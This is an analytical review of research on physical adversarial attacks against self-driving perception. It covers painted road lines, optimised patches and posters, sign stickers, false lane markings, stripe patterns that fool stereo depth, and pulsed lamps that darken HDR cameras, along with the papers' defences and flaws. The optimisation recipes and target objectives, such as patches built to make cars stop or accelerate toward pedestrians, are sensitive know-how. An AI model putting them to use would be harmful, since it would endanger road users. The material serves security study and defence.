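With the absolute steering difference as the score, the car left the road in 99.2% of the guided drives on the right bend and hit something in 95.2%. On the straight road, it left the road in 9.3% and hit something in 7.5%. On the left bend, it never left the road or hit anything.

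Boloor and colleagues looked for the reason by tracing the network's strongest internal signals back to the pixels that caused them. In a clean frame from the right bend, these pixels followed the double yellow line, and the network's steering output was +0.58, to the right. With two black lines painted on the road, the strongest signals came from those lines, and the output changed to −0.18, slightly left. A clean left bend gave a similar output, −0.24, with the strongest signals coming from the kerb. The researchers therefore suspect that the network responded to the painted lines as it would to a kerb. They compared only single frames, which illustrates this explanation but doesn't test it. Nearly all the harmful pairs of lines on right bends lay at angles between 90 and 115 degrees, which also fits the explanation.

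The shape of the road may also matter. The simulated traffic drives on the right, so a car takes a right bend on the inside, where the curve is tighter. It must steer more there than on a left bend, and if it fails to turn right, it crosses the opposite lane and leaves the road.

These results also hint that the car tends to veer left. The absolute steering difference counts errors in either direction, yet with this score every drive with a violation included entering the opposite lane, on the left. A car that ran off to the right would have left the road without entering that lane. However, the 600 drives in one search use many similar patterns, so each type of road provides little more than one observation, and three such observations would all fall on the same side by chance 1 time in 4.

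The lean also did not extend to junctions, where Boloor and colleagues tried to make the car take a chosen wrong route without committing any violation. The lines turned the car right instead of straight on in 14.8% of drives and right instead of left in 14.3%, but left instead of right in only 1.4% and left instead of straight on in none. The low rates also show that causing a chosen outcome is much harder than causing just any failure.

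Some patterns caused violations with both networks, but the paper gives no transfer rate.

### What model access adds

Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*, tested up to five coloured rectangles on 40 stretches of road. They compared Bayesian optimisation with a gradient method that requires the network's weights. The gradient method needed 61 simulator runs instead of 1,000 because it calculates how to change the rectangles by pasting them into recorded frames.

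The penalties below are averages for attacks with five rectangles. Each lane violation adds 2 points, hitting a vehicle or static object adds 6, and hitting a pedestrian adds 9.

| Road | Bayesian optimisation | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.69 | 4.86 |
| Left bend | 5.60 | 6.65 |
| Right bend | 7.92 | 9.04 |

Right bends were again the easiest to attack, and the evidence is stronger than in the earlier result because it comes from 12 right bends with ten drives on each. Straight roads looked fairly safe under the black-box search but much less safe under the gradient method, so a weak result from a black-box attack may reflect a poor search rather than a robust car.

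The gradient method also had to deal with the car's corrections, since the pattern had to keep working after the car started to drift. To capture what the camera would see then, Yang and colleagues recorded a drive with random steering errors to the left and another with errors to the right, in addition to a normal drive. They built one pattern to push the car left and another to push it right, and kept the stronger one. Adding the two extra recordings raised the average penalty from 4.17 to 6.65. An attacker without queries could use the same method on a surrogate.

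Yang and colleagues designed their patterns for a clear noon, and the patterns were less effective at sunset. The penalty fell from 6.65 to 4.37 for the gradient method and from 4.73 to 2.67 for Bayesian optimisation.

### Patches against complete driving agents

In these early tests, the network's steering value went straight to the car. Newer agents in CARLA have controllers and rules between the model and the wheels. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong and colleagues, November 2025) attacks agents with all these parts in place. The attacker has the weights of the model that processes the camera images but knows nothing about the controller, the rules or the other sensors. The attacker also cannot change the patch after placing it on the road.

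The three victim models produce different outputs. NEAT (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) predicts waypoints. TCP, from *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022), predicts both waypoints and control values and combines them. Rails predicts control values directly.

To stop a car that follows waypoints, Wong and colleagues looked for a patch that minimises

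Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖²

where the car is at (0, 0). The sum is smallest when all the waypoints lie on top of the car, which amounts to an instruction to stay put. For Rails, they maximised the braking value instead. The steering attacks aimed for a chosen angle and speed, either to send the car into the opposite lane on a straight road or to make it miss a right turn.

| Agent | Stopping | Steering |
|---|---|---|
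| TCP | Stopped | The predicted direction changed but the steering did not; the car left its lane only when the researchers switched off the GPS rules |
| NEAT | Stopped | The predicted direction changed but the steering did not, even without the GPS rules |
| Rails | Stopped | Not tried |

For TCP, the researchers also tried a patch of random noise and one built without corrections for colour and lighting. Neither stopped the car, so the computed pattern mattered. They ran the test three times with the same result. But all the stopping tests used one stretch of road, and the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so daylight could not bleach the colours as it might on a real road.

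The researchers also built a new patch for each agent. The method worked on all three, but the paper does not test whether a patch built for TCP would stop NEAT or Rails. The result therefore shows that the agents have a similar weakness, but not whether an attacker could exploit it without access to the victim's weights.

### Why steering errors did not reach the wheels

TCP and NEAT both receive GPS target points along the route. If the direction of the predicted waypoints differs too much from that of the next target, a rule uses the target's direction instead. Wong and colleagues tested this rule by replacing the model's output with a constant left turn. The car still stayed in its lane, but it left the lane when they switched the rule off. From the routes in one simulated town, they calculated that this rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations.

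The remaining protection in NEAT probably comes from its low-level controller. Such a controller, known as PID, computes the steering from the current error e, the accumulated past error and the latest change:

u = K_p·e + K_i·Σe + K_d·Δe

where the K values are fixed weights. A brief or irregular error may therefore have little effect on the steering. NEAT's controller did pass on the constant left turn once the rule was off, so it does not block every wrong direction. The patch may just have produced an error that was too small or too short.

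An attacker faces fewer obstacles in stopping the car. Wu and colleagues explain that TCP takes its speed from the distance between waypoints and its steering from their direction, with a separate controller for each. The GPS rule compares only directions, so waypoints bunched together in front of the car do not trigger it. NEAT works in a similar way, but its speed also depends on whether the model detects a red light, which might give an attacker a second way to stop the car.

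This difference would be hard to remove. A route shows where the car should go but not whether a child is standing on the road. An agent with only cameras has no independent way to check whether a stop is necessary, and a rule that overrode unexpected stops would be dangerous. A stop also tends to last, because the patch stays in view while the car is stationary, whereas a steering error soon changes the view.

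### Speed errors and steering errors

GPS targets can correct a car's steering even without explicit rules. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one version of Transfuser with target points and another with simple commands such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed far from them, while the version with commands completed 56% and did so 0.86 times per kilometre. When they forced cars out of their lanes, models with target points steered towards the nearest one. These points lie in the lane centre, about 30 metres apart on average, so steering towards them regularly cancels accumulated steering errors.

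This may help explain why the cars in the tests by Sahu and colleagues nearly always stayed in their lanes, even when disturbed images led them to hit other vehicles. But target points can also cause errors. If the next one lies beyond a bend, the car may head straight for it. Jaeger and colleagues show TCP and Transfuser driving into the opposite lane this way without any attack. An attack that made a model rely more on its target points could therefore push the car towards the inside of the next bend.

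Speed has no such anchor, and uncertainty affects it directly. The expert driver in the training data had target speeds of 29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h. Transfuser, which predicts a single set of waypoints, learned to drive at speeds in between when several were plausible. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to driving at 29 km/h and 5% to stopping, for an average of 27.6 km/h. If a perturbation makes it less certain, and the probabilities shift to 60% and 40%, the car slows to 17.4 km/h.

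On an open road, an untargeted attack on such an agent seems more likely to cause slowing or stopping than a swerve to a particular side. At a red light the same effect would be dangerous, because a model that had been certain of stopping might now assign a 20% probability to driving on, and the car would creep forward at 5.8 km/h. Nobody has tested this prediction with an untargeted patch. Wong and colleagues targeted stopping, so their success shows that it is possible, but not that it is the usual result. Boloor and colleagues' untargeted lines did cause swerves, but in a network without GPS targets. Rails also has none, so it would have been the most informative agent for a steering attack.

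### Posters built on one model and tested on another

Fernandez and colleagues' April 2026 study focuses on transfer. Their attacker can query public vision-language driving models but does not know which one a car uses. The attacker places a poster on a bus shelter near a crosswalk, or on a billboard beside a highway with a concrete barrier on the right.

They built each patch by a method called natural evolution strategies, which estimates a gradient from the model's answers:

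1. Start with a patch θ of random noise.
2. Draw 20 random changes εᵢ. For each one, show the model the scene with θ + σεᵢ and with θ − σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the change.
3. Give each answer a loss J, which falls as the answer gets closer in meaning to a chosen sentence. For the crosswalk, the sentence advises accelerating because the road is clear. For the highway, it advises turning right.
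4. Move the patch a small step against the estimated gradient, (1/20σ) Σᵢ [J(θ + σεᵢ) − J(θ − σεᵢ)]·εᵢ.
5. Repeat 150 times.

This comes to 6,000 candidate patches, and the paper also reports about 6,000 queries. But the loss for each candidate is an average over five slightly altered images. If each image needs a separate query, the true number is 30,000.

Since the attacker wants one specific unsafe action, the study says more about transfer than about untargeted failure.

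The table gives absolute success rates, the share of frames in which the model recommended the attacker's chosen action. The first figure in each cell is for the crosswalk and the second is for the highway.

| Patch built on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% / 78.3% | 58.3% / 61.7% | 62.1% / 65.4% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% / 64.2% | 84.4% / 85.7% | 68.5% / 70.8% |
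| LeapVAD | 65.2% / 68.1% | 72.1% / 74.3% | 71.7% / 73.9% |

The patches succeeded in 58.3–74.3% of frames on a model they had not been built for. The headline transfer rates of 73–91% are the crosswalk rates divided by the success rate on the source model. Counting any answer that moved in the attacker's direction as a success gives 64.7–79.4% of frames.

These rates are high for a victim model that the attacker never queried. The faint patterns in *Off the Rails*, by contrast, showed near-zero transfer between families of path planners.

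In a companion paper, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) found that the same three models gave the unsafe advice in only 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without a patch. Neither paper reports a test with an ordinary advertisement in the same place, which would have been an easy control to add. Kong and colleagues' random car texture caused no failures in Dolphins, which makes it less likely that any unusual picture would cause them.

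### Whether a shared encoder explains the transfer

Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to similar vision encoders. They report that patches transfer better between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they describe as CLIP-based, than between either model and OmniDrive, which uses an EVA-CLIP encoder.

The paper's figures do not support this. Patches transferred between Dolphins and LeapVAD succeeded in 62.1% and 65.2% of crosswalk frames, depending on the direction, while those transferred between OmniDrive and LeapVAD succeeded in 68.5% and 72.1%, the highest of any pair. The reported transfer rates obscure this, apparently because of a calculation error. The paper gives a rate of 0.85 for the LeapVAD patch tested on OmniDrive, but its own formula gives 72.1 / 71.7, or 1.01. The reported number matches 72.1 / 84.4, which divides by OmniDrive's success rate instead of LeapVAD's.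 The highway table has the same problem.

The ranking of the models also changes in absolute terms. Dolphins was the least affected by patches from other models, averaging 63.5% at the crosswalk compared with about 65% for the other two, although the paper calls it the most vulnerable to them.

CLIP-type encoders may still explain why transfer was high for all pairs. OmniDrive's encoder, EVA-CLIP, is a variant of CLIP, so OmniDrive is not a clear contrast. The paper also describes LeapVAD inconsistently, calling its encoder CLIP-based in the text but listing Qwen-VL-7B, a complete vision-language model, in a table. A better test would include a driving model whose encoder was not trained on captions.

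Differences of a few points between models are not reliable, because each figure comes from five drives with 8 to 12 frames per drive. For OmniDrive at the crosswalk, the companion paper reports 71.8%, while the transfer study reports 84.4% with the same search method and apparently the same scene. The companion paper also describes querying only Dolphins during the search, so it is unclear whether the other models had patches of their own.

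The team also built one patch by querying all three models together. It succeeded in 64.3% of frames on Dolphins, 69.8% on OmniDrive and 63.5% on LeapVAD. Each rate is slightly below the best crosswalk result from a patch built on a single other model. This is surprising, because using several surrogates usually improves transfer and this patch was built with queries to every victim.

### From unsafe advice to unsafe driving

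Both papers describe their tests as closed-loop, but their scores measure only what the models recommended in each frame. Neither reports collision data or vehicle paths, so it is unknown how often a car would have followed those recommendations.

In the companion paper, the unsafe advice lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, taken half a second apart. A filter that waits for three to five matching answers would not have stopped it. However, the highway figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's report that all the attacks failed beyond 30 metres, because a car at 85 km/h travels 70 to 80 metres in seven or eight frames.

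The patches also changed what the models described. At the crosswalk, Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3% of frames without a patch and in 21.2% with one. For LeapVAD, the share fell from 94.6% to 48.2%, and with the patch it recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames. If both figures cover the same frames, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating in at least 16.6% of them. Some of this overlap may come from the scoring method, which searches for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing" and would count "no pedestrian ahead" as a detection.

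The models gave the chosen unsafe advice slightly more often on the highway, where the advice was to turn right, than at the crosswalk, where it was to accelerate. In a complete car, the crosswalk attack could well succeed more often, because a rule like the one in TCP might block a turn that leads away from the route but would not block acceleration straight ahead towards a pedestrian.

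## Trials with real cameras and production vehicles

Researchers can inspect every part of a simulated car, but makers of production cars usually keep their networks and the rules around them secret. A pattern that fools public models may therefore fail on the road for reasons outsiders can't see. Trials with traffic signs come closest to an untargeted, no-query attack on such cars.

### Traffic signs on four commercial cars

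In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that hide a sign from an object detector. This is a different team from the Wang team that developed CAD. They built the patterns using two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and stuck the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They then tested the signs on four car models from 2023 and 2024, without querying the cars first. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the correct sign when the driver needed it, so any error counted.

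A person drove each car past the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park in sunny weather. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits. These five pairings of car and sign type, tested with three attacks and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations, and the researchers ran each one three times. The cars displayed every sign correctly when it had no sticker. The table combines the results for the two surrogates.

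| Attack | Transfer rate in the original study | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked every time. Both successes involved the stop sign and the same car. RP₂ worked only with Faster R-CNN as its surrogate, and SIB only with YOLO v5. An attacker without feedback would not have known which surrogate to choose.

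Earlier transfer rates did not predict success on these cars either. FTE had the highest rate and had fooled a commercial car in its original study, but it failed on all four cars here. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the code was not public. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the surrogates, so poor reproduction is unlikely to explain the failures.

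With only three runs, an attack that works half the time would fail every run 1 time in 8. Some of the 28 failures may therefore hide a moderate effect, but it is very unlikely that most do.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that black-box attacks consistently fooled one commercial car's sign reader in real driving conditions. The later trials suggest that such a result may not apply to other cars, or even to another type of sign on the same car.

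### Why it is hard to hide a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, and waited up to a minute. They then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory and reacted as if it were still there, whereas an ordinary object tracker typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

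This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose that the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and that the attack succeeds at each with probability x. The chances of success for the whole approach are

- hiding a real sign: xᵐ
- making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a false-sign attack 97%. Averaging over single frames would give both a success rate of 50%.

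Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to measurements on six public detectors that the attacker had not used as surrogates. The three hiding attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average, but their estimated success rate over a whole approach to the sign was 12.6%. For SIB, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear. The formula treats the chances of success at different moments as independent, but a sticker that works in one second will probably work in the next, so the true gap between hiding and faking a sign is probably smaller.

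Sign memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks on the road. All 18 attack runs on Car 1 failed even though it did not store signs, and the only car that any attack fooled was Car 2, which did store them.

The low speed may have made the cars look safer than they are. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, it would hide it for the whole distance about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about two thirds of the time at 30 mph. The two patterns that worked on car 2 must therefore have been very effective, because they hid the sign throughout a slow approach in every run.

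None of these cars moved wrongly, since a person was driving and the test measured only the dashboard display. Wang and colleagues informed all the manufacturers and agreed not to identify the cars, saying only that they tested four of five models from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai.

### A false lane for Tesla's Autopilot

A production car did drive into the wrong lane in an older trial, but the researchers had much more access to it. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) attacked the lane detection of a Tesla Model S running 2018 Autopilot software. They didn't know how the network worked, but by analysing the firmware they found a way to change the camera image in the computer's memory and read the lane image the network produced. This made it a query-based black-box attack, the kind available to someone who owns the same model of car.

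They looked for a faint marking that the network would detect as a strong lane line. For a marking x, the score was

S(x) = visibility of the false lane / visibility of the marking

The search started with random markings and used their scores to choose better ones. It found markings for five camera images from different places, including a dim garage and a dirty road surface. The marking added to one image was only 12 of 255 brightness levels brighter than the ground. The network was too sensitive to faint markings, possibly because a lane detector also has to recognise worn lines.

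Jing and colleagues then put small white stickers on the ground and drove towards them from 15 metres to 3 metres away. The lane detector found a false lane in both bright and dark conditions. Stickers parallel to the direction of travel worked better than those at an angle.

The driving test took place at a crossroads, where the painted lines stop and the car has no real lane to follow. With automatic steering on and an average speed above 40 km/h, the car followed the false lane to the left, ended up 5.1 metres off course and continued in the oncoming lane. CAD's trials had also caused wrong movements, but in small robot vehicles.

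Jing and colleagues describe one such drive and give no success rate. The car swerved left because of where they placed the stickers, so the swerve is not evidence that Autopilot tends to err to that side. An untargeted attacker would accept a false lane on either side, but would still need markings that the network detects. The stickers came from a search on the victim's software, so the trial does not show that an attacker who could not query that software could find them.

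The paper argues that a driver could not react in time, because the car would move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, while drivers need 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to something unexpected. The shorter time looks like a geometric estimate, since it matches a car that instantly starts travelling at 30° to the road at 40 km/h. Starting from straight travel, the car would need a sideways acceleration of at least

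2 · 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12 m/s²

which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At a more realistic 4 m/s², the swerve would take about 1.6 seconds. A driver who reacted after 1.3 seconds could intervene before it was complete, but the car would already be 3.4 metres off course.

Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and stressed that drivers must pay full attention while automatic steering is on. It mentioned no plan for a fix. Jing and colleagues suggest rejecting lane lines that are unusually thin or turn sharply, and comparing the detected lane with oncoming traffic, radar and satellite positioning, but they did not test these defences. Tesla has since replaced much of this software, so the result is weak evidence about its current cars.

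Vehicle regulations may give manufacturers little reason to act. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao found that the rules focus on the vehicle and its components and largely neglect threats from the driving environment.

### How stripes change a measured distance

An attacker may not need a surrogate or a search if the weakness lies in how a camera measures distance. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed in *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026) that simple repeating patterns can make stereo cameras misjudge an obstacle's distance. With the ZED2, a commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

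A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, while a distant one hardly moves. The software finds the same point in both images and measures the horizontal shift between them, called the disparity d. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, depth is inversely proportional to disparity:

z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b the distance between the lenses.

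Stripes make it hard to find the same point, because each stripe looks like its neighbours. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, describe this with a matching cost C, which is low when two parts of the images look alike. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

for any whole number n. Several disparities therefore fit almost equally well, although only one is right.

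Take a camera with f · b = 84 and a striped obstacle 12 metres away. The correct disparity is 7 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 3 pixels, the software may choose a neighbouring stripe:

| Match | Disparity | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct stripe | 7 pixels | 12 m |
| Neighbour that increases the disparity | 10 pixels | 8.4 m |
| Neighbour that reduces the disparity | 4 pixels | 21 m |

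Too large a disparity makes the obstacle appear closer, and too small a disparity makes it appear farther away. The same 3-pixel mistake can move it 9 metres farther away but only 3.6 metres closer. This may be why the largest shift that Bhupathiraju and colleagues found was away from the camera. An obstacle can also never appear closer by more than its actual distance.

The geometry does not determine which stripe the software selects. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how the camera divides the scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two images. A stripe rarely covers a whole number of pixels, so a wrong neighbour may fit slightly better than the correct stripe. The team reports fine control over the estimated distance, which is more than an untargeted attacker needs. An error in either direction could be dangerous, since a car may brake for no reason or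 too late.

A wrong match changes the obstacle's apparent distance but hardly changes its direction, so the attack should affect braking much more than steering. Speed was also easier to attack than steering in the simulated tests with patches, because route information did not correct it.

### Half a second of false distance

In a test with a real vehicle and sensors, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was. The announcement doesn't give the speed or number of runs for this test. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

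A car travels 5.6 metres in half a second at 40 km/h, so the pattern could be gone before anyone looks for it. The danger continues after the pattern disappears, because other drivers still have to react to the braking. With the reaction times Jing and colleagues cite, a following driver at 40 km/h covers another 13 to 15 metres before braking. If both cars brake equally hard, they will collide unless the gap between them was at least that long.

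Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two traditional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and a second commercial camera, the Intel RealSense D435. The University of Florida reports the same weakness across sensors, algorithms and AI models. All of these systems have to match points between images, so the attack can work on different models even if they have not learned similar features.

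Research on computed patches supports this explanation. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested nine stereo models and found that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly. Its method searches among simple visual patterns that break the assumptions behind stereo matching, and these patterns transferred better.

A repeating pattern alone is not always enough to fool a model that estimates distance. In one test in *DepthVanish*, the estimated distance to a patch with a plain repeating pattern was 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7. The model may have used the area around the small patch to choose the correct match, or the pattern's spacing may have been unsuitable. Xing and colleagues had to optimise the spacing as well as the texture, and the resulting striped patch also fooled an Intel RealSense camera.

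*DoubleStar* (2021) also fooled stereo cameras, using strong beams to create two bright spots. The software matched the spots as if they were a single object and detected a false obstacle close to the camera. Stripes are harder to guard against because they are common in ordinary surroundings, such as on fences. Sara Rampazzi, who led the 2026 research, therefore considers the problem a safety issue even without an attacker.

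Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed comparing the similarity scores of possible matches so the software can detect an ambiguous pattern and suppress the wrong distance. For neural networks, they changed the models rather than just adding more striped images to the training data. They tested the approach in simulation and with a real vehicle.

### Pulsed light and cameras with several exposures

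Light can also disturb the image before any matching or recognition begins. Many cameras use temporal HDR (high dynamic range), which combines several exposures of different lengths into one picture. Short exposures preserve bright areas and long ones reveal dark areas. The method works only if the lighting stays the same between exposures.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this assumption with a pulsed lamp. The extra light that exposure b receives is

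Q_b = E · ∫ p(t) dt

where E is the strength of the light at the camera and p(t) describes the pulses during that exposure. In one sensor design, the long exposure lasts 50 milliseconds and the short one 0.8. Pulses may therefore fall in the long exposure but miss the short one. If the software then discards the long exposure as too bright, it is left with a nearly black one, and the added light makes the final picture darker. This is only one possible outcome, since each manufacturer combines exposures differently.

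The attacker does not need to know how the camera combines its exposures or see its output. The attack also needs no surrogate driving model, because the light acts on the camera itself, as do electromagnetic interference and the sound in *Poltergeist*.

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors with the lamp 2 metres away. They compared the pulsed light with steady light of equal measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. The table gives the share of frames that were at least 80% darker than the comparison frames.

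| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak, onn and Raspberry Pi AI cameras | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with other lights is a valuable control, but it can exaggerate the darkening. With the Wyze camera, the typical brightness was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with steady light and 9.0 with the pulsed light. The pulsed light therefore made the picture far darker than steady light did, but only about 20% darker than it was without an attack. Even so, the camera switched on its night lighting in all ten trials with the pulsed light and in none of the 20 with the other lights.

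HDR may explain the most extreme failures, but strong pulses can evidently disturb cameras without it too. When the threshold for a dark frame is 50% darker instead of 80%, the camera without HDR had dark frames 30.3% of the time compared with random flashes, more than the iPhone's 25.1%.

### A parked car with openpilot

Domeke and colleagues also tested the comma 3X, a device that adds the driver-assistance software openpilot to a car. They parked the car outdoors and placed the lamp 3 metres straight ahead at camera height. The screen showed a green planned path when the road was clear and a red blocked path when an object was in front of the car. It showed neither when the lamp was pulsing.

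Because the car was parked, the researchers could not tell whether openpilot would brake, continue briefly or hand control back to the driver when it displayed no path. They did not observe the software's internal decisions and do not claim that detection or planning failed. They also did not compare the result with a steady light in this test, so an ordinary bright lamp 3 metres away might have had the same effect.

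In 23 of 100 recorded frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead, with glare around them. The pedestrian's contrast with the background increased, so the measurements do not show that a detector would have missed the person.

Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulations, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. A lamp on a vehicle ahead could stay in range for longer. From 4 metres away, the strongest simulated lamp darkened the image by 80% at night but only 3.5% in daylight.

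As a defence, Domeke and colleagues compare the exposures before combining them and leave out one whose brightness does not match the others. In 756 simulated night images, the method detected the disturbed exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The typical brightness error fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. But the disturbance was always in the longest of three exposures, and the method might do worse if the light reached several of them. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers 20 frames a second. Domeke and colleagues do not expect the attack to transfer directly to sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same moment, which have no gap between exposures.
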